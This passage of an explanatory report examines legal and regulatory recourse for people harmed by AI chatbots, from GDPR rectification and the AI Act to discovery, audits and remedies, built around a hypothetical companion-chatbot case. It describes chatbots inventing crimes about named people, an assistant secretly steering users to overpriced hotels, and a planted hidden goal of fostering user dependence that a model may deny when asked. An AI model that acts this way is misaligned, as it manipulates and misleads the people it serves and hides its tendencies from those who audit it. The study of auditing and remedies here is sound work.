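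Settlements can also keep useful information from the public. Garcia's case settled before a trial could answer questions whose answers would have helped other families, including whether Google knew of the danger. If discovery uncovers a hidden behaviour and the parties agree to keep the evidence secret, other users may remain exposed to it.

Defenders of litigation can reply that it is sometimes quick and cheap. Moffatt's claim went to a tribunal for small disputes, and American lawyers often take injury cases for a share of any award. A court can also act within days if the danger is urgent. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former partner had used ChatGPT to harass her. The following week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government reported in *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked,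 Judge Says* (2026). She obtained this order even though she was not the user, and without first proving that the chatbot was defective.

Conway's ruling remains public after the settlement, and later plaintiffs can cite it, though other courts don't have to follow it. Garcia chose to settle, and a rule that forced families to go to trial for the public's benefit would put them through years of further litigation. States can pursue questions of public interest instead, and their settlements are usually public.

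John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the people a system harmed but not those it helped, so heavy liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a serious argument against making developers pay for every injury. It has less force against negligence, where the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, or against California's balancing test for design defects, which takes the benefits into account.

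Whether a lawsuit is worthwhile also depends on the size of the harm. A death can justify years of litigation, but a €50 overcharge for a hotel room can't, even if the same hidden preference caused 100,000 families to be overcharged. Unless those families can sue together, or a public authority acts for them, the company may keep most of the money.

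## Recourse through regulators, data rights and complaints

A family that overpaid €50 for a hotel room needs a remedy that costs less than €50. Surveys in the European Union suggest that some consumers are reluctant to go to court however much they have lost, especially if they are older, less educated or living alone. A complaint to a regulator is usually free, needs no lawyer, and can lead to an order that protects everyone who uses the product.

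Sceptics reply that a free complaint is worth little if nobody has time to deal with it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU supervisor of OpenAI's use of personal data and also oversees many other technology companies. According to the law firm Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (2026), the commission had 295 staff and received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45% in a year, though that total includes simple queries. Mondaq's *A Record-Breaking Year* reports that 3,385 cases went on to the complaint-handling process and that the commission concluded 2,569 complaints. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that contacts rose further in early 2026, to 60% above their 2024 level, largely because people now use language models to write complaints.

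Another objection is that legislators designed data rights for databases. An official can correct a wrong entry in a person's file, but a language model has no separate file for each person.

### What the GDPR lets a person demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. It protects people whether or not they use the chatbot, so a person can rely on it if the chatbot's reply to a stranger contains a false accusation against them.

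The accuracy principle in Article 5 requires a company to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Article 15 gives people a right of access, which includes a copy of their data and any available information about where it came from. They can demand correction of inaccurate data under Article 16, and erasure under Article 17 in certain cases, such as when the company had no lawful basis for using the data.

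The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. A dissatisfied person can complain to the data protection authority in their own country. The authority can order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It does not award compensation, which the person has to seek from the company or in court.

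The family in the hotel example would get only limited help from these rights. The assistant said nothing false about them, so there is no personal data to correct. They could still use the right of access to ask for a copy of their conversation.

Companies may also dispute whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that it does not, because training turns text into fragments of words and abstract numbers. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, reply that encrypted information about someone is also unreadable, yet it remains personal data for a company that has the key. A model can similarly turn its numbers back into a sentence about a particular person. They concede that the commissioner may be right about people who have no presence online. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which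 brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each case.

### One false quotation and no record to correct

Reuben Binns, Edwards's co-author, was himself the subject of a false statement. A website quoted "Dr. Reuben Binns, professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge" on whether an AI could replace the actor who played Hagrid in the Harry Potter films. Binns works at Oxford and did not recall speaking to the website. He and Edwards assume for the sake of argument that ChatGPT wrote the quotation, though they can't prove it.

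If a database listed Binns under Cambridge, an employee could change the entry to "Oxford", and every later search would return the right university. A language model instead has weights that make some tokens more likely than others after "Dr. Reuben Binns, professor of". It usually picks each token at random according to these probabilities, so it may answer "Oxford" to one user and "Cambridge" to the next. Users can also ask about him in more ways than anyone can test.

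Even finding the source of an error is difficult. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI told a person who had complained in the Netherlands that its training data has no index by person. The company could search for an identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the complainant. There may also be no false passage to find, because the model could have combined Binns's name with a university that appears in thousands of sentences about other professors.

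### What filtering, retraining, unlearning and editing achieve

A filter checks the user's prompt or the model's answer and blocks certain content. After the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff complained that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, OpenAI apparently put a filter on his name. Filters are quick and inexpensive to add, and they can stop the most obvious repetitions of a falsehood. But a filter for "Reuben Binns" would miss a question about "the Oxford professor quoted on Hagrid", and would block accurate answers about Binns and anyone else with his name. A filter also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

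A company can also have the model search the web before it answers. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that after OpenAI added web search for questions about people, ChatGPT stopped calling the Norwegian complainant, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a murderer. For many people this may be the most useful fix. It would be less reliable for Binns, because a search could find the website with the invented quotation.

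Retraining means removing text from the training data and training the model again. It is the most thorough way to remove a falsehood that the model learned from a particular text, but it is slow and expensive. It is poorly suited to a falsehood that appears nowhere in the training data. Deleting everything about Binns, for example, would also delete the correct information that he works at Oxford, and the new model might generate claims about him without any data to base them on.

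Machine unlearning tries to reduce the influence of selected training data without retraining the model from scratch. In one version, the developer trains the model in segments and saves the weights along the way, so that only the affected part has to be redone, but the developer must plan for this before training starts. Binns and Edwards report that unlearning tends to make a model worse at other tasks, especially when there is more data to remove. They expect it to work best for people the model has some information about but who do not appear in too many documents, and think Binns may be one of them. Their evidence dates from 2024, and most of the tests measured whether a document's influence had been removed, though a document may contain information about many people.

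Rectification requires replacing information instead of deleting it. Binns and Edwards describe a method by Meng and colleagues that locates a fact in the weights and edits it. The method treats one of the model's tables of weights, W, as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers k represents the subject, and multiplying W by k gives the information the layer returns. In simplified form, the edit is:

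W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here v is the information the layer should return. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and Binns's k is (1, 0). The layer returns (2, 0), which stands for "Cambridge". If v is (0, 2), for "Oxford", the edit changes the rows to (0, 1) and (2, 3), so the layer returns v for Binns. The edit also changes the result for a subject represented by (1, 1), from (3, 3) to (1, 5), because that vector partly overlaps with Binns's. The result for (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with his, stays at (1, 3). The full method includes a correction that reduces such side effects.

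Such edits can still work when a question is rephrased, and Meng and colleagues claim that a later version can insert tens of thousands of facts. But correcting Binns's university would not stop the model from inventing another quotation. Binns and Edwards suggest combining several measures. If a complete correction would badly damage the model, they suggest basing the amount of correction required on the severity of the harm. An invented murder would then justify more effort than a wrong date of birth.

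### What happened to the complaints

In its two complaints, the privacy organisation noyb asks regulators to decide what a company must do about such errors. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). The story included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children, which made it more believable. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and to consider a fine. noyb argues that a disclaimer about possible mistakes cannot replace the duty of accuracy. OpenAI said at the time that it was still reviewing the case, according to The Decoder.

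The Irish commission has since taken over as lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending ten months after it was filed. The earlier complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, went to the Austrian authority in April 2024 and then to Ireland. It was still pending after 19 months, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

The Dutch complaint did end, but it concerned access to data and an objection to training, not a false output. The complainant asked OpenAI for their data in June 2023 and went to the Dutch authority in October. The Irish commission received the file in April 2024 and wrote to OpenAI in September. OpenAI supplied a copy of the data the next month, but the complainant said they were still dissatisfied. OpenAI then promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The commission later wrote to the complainant, received no answer, and treated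 the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. The record is dated May 2025, almost two years after the original request.

Other people complained to authorities in Poland and France, and Spain opened an investigation. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that by March 2026 only Italy had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and that a court had just annulled it. Italy's authority, the Garante, had fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for breaches concerning the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks, a data leak and a public information campaign. None of the breaches concerned false statements about people, so the decision would not have settled what the accuracy principle requires even if the court had upheld it.

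The Tribunale di Roma (2026) did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its main EU establishment in one country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority. Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, and the court held that Italy should have transferred the case then. *Establish, Then Escape?* criticises this reasoning because Ireland may have no power over breaches that ended before the subsidiary existed, which would leave no authority able to punish them.

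Regulators have had more success changing how companies operate. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI within weeks added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. The Irish commission persuaded Meta to delay training on public posts for nearly a year. These changes protect many people, but they do not give Holmen a ruling on what OpenAI owes him.

### What the AI Act gives individuals

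Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The person doesn't have to be a user or prove that they suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision or compensation.

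Article 86 is narrower but more useful to the people it covers. A person can demand an explanation from a deployer that used the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. These systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, include tools for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

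The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, has weakened both rights for now. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement does not remove Articles 85 and 86, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but there are fewer breaches to complain about until the high-risk duties apply. A deployer can also argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

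Most chatbot users will remain outside Article 86 even after 2027:

| Situation | Complaint under Article 85 | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| An employer rejects an applicant because of an AI ranking | Yes, if the employer or provider broke a rule that already applies | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| A chatbot's provider hides the fact that it is an AI | Yes | No |
| A chatbot invents a crime about a named person | Only if somebody also broke a rule in the Act | No |
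| A travel assistant steers a family to an overpriced hotel | Only if somebody also broke a rule in the Act | No |

The Act contains no general rule that a chatbot's answers must be true. It bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a €50 overcharge probably isn't significant. An ordinary user who receives a false or biased answer therefore has no right under the Act to an explanation or a correction.

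The rejected applicant may not have to wait until 2027, because the GDPR already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain its automated penalties to drivers under this right. The right doesn't apply if a person made the decision and used the AI only for advice.

### Consumer agencies and California's companion chatbot law

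Consumer protection law suits the hotel case better, because it covers misleading sales practices whether or not they involve personal data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, seek refunds for customers and monitor a company for years afterwards. It has also ordered some companies to delete models. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

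Agencies elsewhere have similar powers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek over inadequate warnings that its AI could invent answers, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings.

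Agencies choose their cases, and the FTC does not resolve individual complaints. A single report about a hotel will probably just go into a database. The report becomes more useful if many customers report the same problem or an audit shows that the assistant lied about its preferences. State attorneys general also choose their cases, and some are already suing OpenAI.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets some chatbot users sue on their own behalf. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. For users it knows are minors, it must give a break reminder at least every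 three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

A person injured by an operator's violation of this law can sue for an order to stop the violation, for legal fees, and for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The fixed sum matters because distress is hard to value in money, and the legal fees make a small case more attractive to a lawyer. But the plaintiff has to show that the operator breached one of the law's specific duties, not just that the chatbot gave a harmful answer. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the travel assistant. Companies that offer general-purpose chatbots may dispute whether their products count as companions.

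### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer directly

Complaining to the company is usually the quickest step. ChatGPT users can flag a bad answer in the product, and OpenAI also accepts privacy requests through a web portal that doesn't require an account. Under its European privacy policy, people can ask OpenAI to correct facts that ChatGPT gets wrong about them. OpenAI says it may not be able to make every correction, and offers to consider removing their personal data from ChatGPT's output instead.

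Anthropic provides a feedback button in Claude and email addresses for safety and privacy complaints. In its privacy policy, it promises to make a reasonable effort to correct false personal information in Claude's answers, but warns that this may be technically impossible. Pressing the feedback button sends Anthropic the whole conversation. This is useful for an investigation, but users may not want to share a conversation that was intimate.

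These channels could get a harmful answer blocked well before a regulator replies, but they are much less suited to getting an explanation or compensation. Neither company's policy provides for independent review of a refusal, and the company does not have to tell a user who presses the feedback button what it found or changed. Someone who wants a reply within the GDPR's deadline is better off sending a formal privacy request than relying on the button.

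### Obstacles before and after a complaint

Many people never complain because they don't know that an AI system affected them. In February 2017, Pittsburgh began using an algorithm to predict crime, but the public did not learn of it until October 2018. Some harm becomes visible only when victims compare their cases. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, and each could have mistaken this for an ordinary rejection.

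A person who does notice the harm has to choose between the company, several regulators and the courts, whose responsibilities overlap. The company may also deny the problem. When a user described a troubling exchange with a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, one of the association's vice-presidents publicly accused the user of lying. She later deleted the comment and issued a retraction.

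People who complain may also struggle to get evidence. Teachers in Houston could not check the algorithm that scored their performance because its developer treated it as a trade secret. A chatbot's developer, its deployer and the supplier of any search tool it uses may each blame another for the output. Even a successful complaint may not repair all the harm. After protests in 2020, British exam boards replaced algorithm-generated grades with teachers' assessments, but this could not undo students' distress or restore every opportunity they had lost in the meantime.

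### An ombudsman or a collective complaint

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed an AI ombudsman in 2023 to deal with some of these obstacles. An ombudsman investigates disputes independently and informally, usually at no cost to the person complaining. The AI ombudsman would also direct people to the right regulator and report patterns of harm to the government. It could be a new body, or existing ombudsmen for fields such as finance could hire AI specialists. A new body would have more technical knowledge but less experience of judging whether a loan or insurance decision is fair.

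Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman shows what such an office can achieve. After police used the facial recognition service Clearview AI without proper safeguards to identify possible victims of child abuse, the ombudsman ordered them to inform the people affected and to ask Clearview to erase the data. But this ombudsman is also a regulator with legal powers. An AI ombudsman that could only make recommendations would struggle to obtain a system prompt or conversation log from an unwilling company.

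Collective complaints make small losses worth pursuing. The 100,000 overcharged families would have lost €5 million between them. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations, such as consumer groups, act on behalf of many people to seek compensation or an order to stop the practice. It covers breaches of the AI Act, the GDPR and the main consumer protection laws. Groups can also use mediation or arbitration, which is cheaper but usually requires the company's cooperation. Either way, somebody must first discover that the families have a common complaint, since no family could detect the assistant's preference from its own booking.

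## What recourse requires in practice, step by step

In this hypothetical case, Nora, who lives in California, talks every evening for eight months to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend. When she mentions seeing her sister, it sometimes replies that it will miss her, or that nobody else understands her as well. She sees other people less and less, loses her job and spends two weeks in hospital with depression. The app's deployer pays a separate developer to use its model, and neither company intended the chatbot to reply this way.

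The chatbot's tendency comes from AuditBench. One of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted is a hidden goal of making the user attached to the model, which leads it to steer conversations towards an emotional connection. The three suits that Tech Justice Law filed against OpenAI in October 2026 similarly allege that ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it. One plaintiff had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died.

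### Noticing the harm and finding the model

Dependence on a chatbot can feel like friendship, and each message may seem kind, so Nora's sister or doctor may notice the problem before she does. The deployer could notice even earlier, because it can see her hours of use rising. Nora is an adult, so California's break reminders for minors don't cover her.

She might ask the chatbot whether it wants her to depend on it. Its answer wouldn't prove much, because a model with this tendency may deny it, and Prasanna and colleagues found that a model without it sometimes claims to have it.

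NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that people may never bring a claim because they cannot prove, or even recognise, that an AI system harmed them. Nora knows she was talking to an AI system, but she still has to find out which model the app used and whether the deployer changed it during those eight months. She can't rely on the chatbot's own answer here either, because a system prompt can give a model an invented name, as in AuditBench. A line in the app's settings with the model's name, version and date of last change would solve this problem with little effort, but deployers generally don't have to provide one.

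### Preserving the conversation and the configuration

Nora should export the whole conversation before she closes her account, because the worst messages alone are not enough. In its defence against the Raine family, OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Nora's chatbot may also have told her to call her sister. With the full history, her lawyers can count how often it encouraged her to call and how often it discouraged her.

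The two companies hold most of the other records:

| Record | Who usually holds it | What Nora can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Nora and the deployer | Export it and request a copy |
| Notes the app stored about her | Deployer | Request a copy |
| System prompt and its earlier versions | Deployer | Demand in writing that the deployer keep them |
| Model version, sampling settings and filters | Deployer and developer | Send the same demand to both |
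| Weights of that version | Developer | Demand that the developer keep a copy if it retires the model |
| Evidence of the harm | Nora, her doctor and her former employer | Collect medical, work and phone-use records |

She may have little time before the records are deleted. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison explains that OpenAI previously deleted temporary chats and the API output of paying customers after 30 days. Companion apps often get their replies through an API like this, so a model developer with the same policy would delete its copy of each reply after 30 days.

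In American federal courts, a company that should expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic evidence, and a judge can penalise it if it doesn't. A letter from Nora's lawyer makes it hard for the companies to claim they didn't expect a lawsuit, but it doesn't help if the records are already gone or were never made. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but most companion chatbots don't fall into that category.

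Keeping every intimate conversation would create a different danger, because the records could leak. Deployers could avoid much of this danger by storing the model version, prompt version and settings behind each reply separately from the conversation. That record need not contain anything about Nora, so the deployer could keep it for years and still let her decide when to delete her messages.

An affected person who never used the chatbot has no conversation to export. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her, alleges that OpenAI refuses to provide his full chat history, according to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025).

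### Reproducing a random output

Nora's expert wants to show that the model really does produce such replies. She gives the same version of the model the conversation up to the point of a harmful reply, and has it write the next reply many times. Each attempt can differ, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the model's choices of token vary:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

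Here z_i is the model's score for token i. Suppose only two openings are possible, a harmless one with a score of 2 and "I'll miss you" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, which Sheshadri and colleagues used to test their auditing tools, the model produces "I'll miss you" 12% of the time. At 0.5, the rate falls to 1.8%. An expert who doesn't know the app's temperature could therefore be wrong about the rate by a factor of more than six.

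She also shouldn't expect to see the same words again. If a reply has 50 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 0.8, that exact reply would appear about once in 70,000 attempts. Counting replies of the same kind makes more sense, such as any that discourage Nora from seeing somebody. The expert should write down which replies count before the test, and have people classify them without knowing which model wrote each one.

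If such replies appear in 2% of samples, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 samples is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A sample of 100 replies thus has a 13% chance of containing no such reply, so the company could not use a harmless sample of that size to prove that Nora's chatbot never behaved this way. The expert would need 149 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and 228 for a 99% chance.

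A single harmful reply is also weak evidence that Nora's model differs from an ordinary one. If an ordinary model discourages users from seeing people in 0.5% of samples, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 100 samples. But in 10,000 samples, the expert would expect about 200 harmful replies from Nora's model and 50 from the ordinary one, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

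The test still examines only one reply at a time. Nora's dependence grew over eight months, during which the chatbot's replies influenced what she wrote next. The expert could have another model play Nora over a longer conversation, but that model might not react as she did.

None of this is possible if the developer has deleted the version Nora used. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the cost of storage hardly justifies deleting it. No general rule requires developers to keep retired models for people who may later bring a claim.

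### Separating the developer's part from the deployer's

Suppose the system prompt tells the chatbot to be warm and keep the conversation going. The developer says this instruction caused the harm, and the deployer blames the model. An expert with access to both can vary one at a time. In this invented example, she runs 10,000 samples for each combination and counts the replies that discourage Nora from seeing somebody:

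| Model | App's system prompt | Neutral system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model Nora used | 200 | 120 |
| An ordinary comparison model | 50 | 20 |

Keeping the app's prompt but switching to the comparison model would have avoided 150 of the 200 harmful replies (75%). Keeping Nora's model but changing the prompt would have avoided 80 (40%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because some replies required both Nora's model and the app's prompt. Nora's lawyers could reasonably argue that both companies contributed.

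Comparison with a colder model would make the developer look worse, so the expert should use several comparison models or ask both companies to agree on one.

Nora can't run this experiment before she sues, because she has neither the system prompt nor access to the model running without that prompt. Companies also disagree about who should be responsible. In comments to NTIA, Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress, while Salesforce argued that customers are responsible for how they use its general-purpose tools. Nora could sue both companies and let the court divide responsibility once it has the evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate likewise sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft.

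### Getting evidence despite secrecy and privacy

Companies have some good reasons to resist disclosure. A system prompt may contain trade secrets, and sharing a model's weights creates a security risk. Other people's conversations may be the best evidence that Nora's experience was not unusual, but those people never agreed to take part in her lawsuit.

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how a court can deal with the privacy problem. News publishers wanted OpenAI to keep its output logs as evidence. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang first refused to order OpenAI to preserve all of them, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, according to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025). In May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. Days later the court declined to narrow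 the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

OpenAI objected that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and forced it to break its commitment to let them control their data (OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025)). The objection is serious because a person who deletes an intimate conversation has usually never heard of the lawsuit. Later that year, the court ended OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new logs.

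Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million logs after removing identifying details. She found that OpenAI had not shown a privacy risk, given this step and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her ruling. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce conversations from it, but the court rejected this (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026)).

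In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. She also found that a witness the company had chosen to testify for it was not properly prepared, which frustrated the publishers' questioning, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

Nora could ask for a much smaller sample, limited to conversations in which users mention friends or family. But removing names may not protect users of a companion app, because someone who describes an illness, a divorce and a small town could still be recognisable. A judge might also find the request too burdensome for one person's claim.

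A court-appointed expert could avoid much of this exposure. She would work on the companies' computers, count harmful replies in a random sample of conversations, and give the parties totals instead of messages. She could also run the experiment with two models and two prompts without removing the weights from those computers. If she found a phrase that reliably triggered dangerous behaviour, the judge could keep it out of the public record.

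Slater and colleagues found that an audit's design can greatly change its result, so the parties would need to agree on the prompts, scoring rules and number of samples before the tests. American federal judges can appoint their own experts but rarely do. The main risk of relying on one appointed expert is that her mistake could decide the case, so both sides should be able to question her and check her calculations.

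### What an audit adds to Nora's case

Nora may not need an audit to win compensation. If the chatbot told her to stop seeing her sister, the conversation proves what it wrote. For a negligence claim, her lawyers could then argue that the deployer should have foreseen that a product designed to act like a friend might make some people dependent. Moffatt won without an audit, and Garcia's lawsuit didn't need one to survive the motion to dismiss. Insisting on an audit would add cost and shift the argument from Nora's illness to statistics.

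The companies would reply that a few unfortunate messages among thousands don't prove a defect. Many of the messages may also be harmless on their own, since a friend could say "I'll miss you". Nora's case therefore depends on showing a pattern. An audit could show that the model discourages contact with other people far more often than comparable models do, including with users who are not lonely. That would answer the suggestion that the model was only reflecting Nora's mood.

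The conversation should therefore be enough to start a case, and perhaps to win a negligence claim if the messages are blatant. An audit becomes much more important if the messages look innocent, if Nora claims a design defect, or if she wants the court to change the product for everyone. To show that the chatbot caused her depression, which an audit can't do, she needs her medical records, a timeline of her use and evidence about the rest of her life.

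The date of the audit also matters. An audit from before Nora's illness could prove that the company knew about the danger. Her expert can use a later audit to show the model's tendency, but not what the company knew at the time.

The audit itself may be fairly easy, because Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent reliably found a planted version of this tendency through ordinary chat alone. Real behaviour could be subtler than the planted version.

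The companies can commission audits too. NTIA's report cites a warning from The Future Society, a policy organisation, about "liability-washing", in which companies seek outside audits to evade liability. A clean audit would deserve little weight in Nora's case if the auditor had tested only short conversations, because her dependence developed over months.

### Whether companies have a reason not to look

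A developer that audits its own model creates records that Nora's lawyers can demand. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that plaintiffs use companies' internal research as evidence that the companies knew about a harm, and that companies are cutting such research to reduce that legal risk. Their examples of companies or lawyers telling researchers to avoid certain topics come from tobacco and social media. AI developers face the same kind of claim: in July 2026 Tech Justice Law announced a suit on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, alleging that OpenAI had ignored its internal research.

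An audit's value to the deployer depends on what the deployer does with the result. Suppose it expects ten claims of $1 million each. If it has never looked for the tendency, it expects to lose 20% of them, for an expected cost of $2 million. If it finds the tendency and does nothing, the records raise its chance of losing each claim to 60% and the expected cost to $6 million. If it fixes the problem early, only two people are harmed, and the expected cost is $1.2 million even at the higher rate.

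Auditing therefore saves the deployer $800,000, minus the cost of the audit and the repair. But people who depend on a chatbot are also loyal subscribers. If the repair would lose $5 million in subscriptions, the deployer would make more money by not auditing, so deployers have the strongest incentive not to look for harmful behaviour when that behaviour is profitable.

Negligence law weakens this incentive somewhat. A safe harbour could weaken it further by reducing the liability of a company that audited its model and repaired what it found. Few people who commented to NTIA discussed safe harbours, and some of them doubted that AI companies should have one. A safe harbour could also leave Nora without compensation for harm that happened before the repair. American federal courts already have a narrower rule, which stops a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove that the earlier product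 was defective. It doesn't stop the plaintiff from using the audit report.

Chapman and colleagues instead want courts and settlements to require companies to measure the harm at issue. This seems the better solution, because a company under such an order can't choose not to know about the harm, and Nora keeps her claim. But the requirement applies only after somebody has sued, unless legislators adopt the idea too. Companies may also choose measures too narrow to reveal the harm, so Chapman and colleagues want an independent monitor to develop the measures with outside experts.

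### Remedies beyond money

Money could cover Nora's lost wages and treatment, but the companies may pay it without changing the chatbot. Chapman and colleagues mention two jury awards against social media companies, $375 million against Meta in New Mexico and $6 million against Meta and Google in California. They argue that companies can often absorb such payments, and that remedies should also change how the companies behave. They base their proposals on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies, from privacy orders to tobacco and opioid settlements.

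A court could ban specific features that contributed to the harm, such as emotionally manipulative replies meant to prolong a conversation. It could also limit what the chatbot remembers about users. Chapman and colleagues want the default version for minors to have no features that imitate a human, which matters because most people never change the defaults.

If a company built a model with unlawfully collected data, a court could order it to delete both. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them. Such an order wouldn't suit Nora's case unless the developer had obtained its training data unlawfully. It is also difficult to verify that a company has destroyed every copy.

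Other remedies change employees' incentives. Several opioid companies agreed to stop paying staff based on sales volume. A court could similarly stop the deployer from paying bonuses for increasing the time users spend with the chatbot. The independent monitor could inspect internal records, interview employees and supervise audits. Chapman and colleagues leave out staff training because it has not produced structural change, and reject extra consent prompts because people stop reading them.

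A ban on a hidden behaviour needs a measurable limit, because the behaviour is harder to check for than a missing button. An order might require that fewer than one in 1,000 relevant replies discourage a user from seeing other people. Kaur calculates that the monitor would need about 3,000 independent tests without a harmful reply to establish this with 95% confidence. The monitor would have to repeat the tests whenever the companies changed the model or system prompt.

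Chapman and colleagues also propose that companies exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, so that researchers can compare them with everyone else. The comparison could reveal slow effects, such as growing dependence, that short tests miss. In Nora's case, though, the control group must not stay on a version the companies already know is harmful.

The evidence for these proposals has limits. Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies, helped write the report. Many of the precedents show that companies have agreed to such terms, not that the terms worked. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that monitors of American police departments have had uneven results. They also think that state attorneys general and regulators are better placed than private plaintiffs to supervise long-term measurement. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology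 Design* describes a settlement between several states and Meta that includes binding protections for young users but leaves important decisions about how to implement and evaluate them for later.

### Telling other users

Nora is unlikely to be the only person affected. If the chatbot discourages users in 2% of its replies to messages about seeing friends or family, someone who sends 50 such messages has a 64% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. The deployer could email its users, and the developer could warn other companies that use the same model, because a change to one app's system prompt would not protect people who use the model through another app.

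Data breach laws often require companies to notify people when their personal information leaks, but companies have no comparable general duty to tell users about a model's harmful tendency. A court order or settlement could require a company to do so. The notice should name the affected versions and dates, describe the behaviour in ordinary language, and explain where to get help. It should come from a person at the company instead of the chatbot, which might play down the warning. A sudden shutdown could distress people who depend on the app, so the deployer may need to change it gradually and offer them support.

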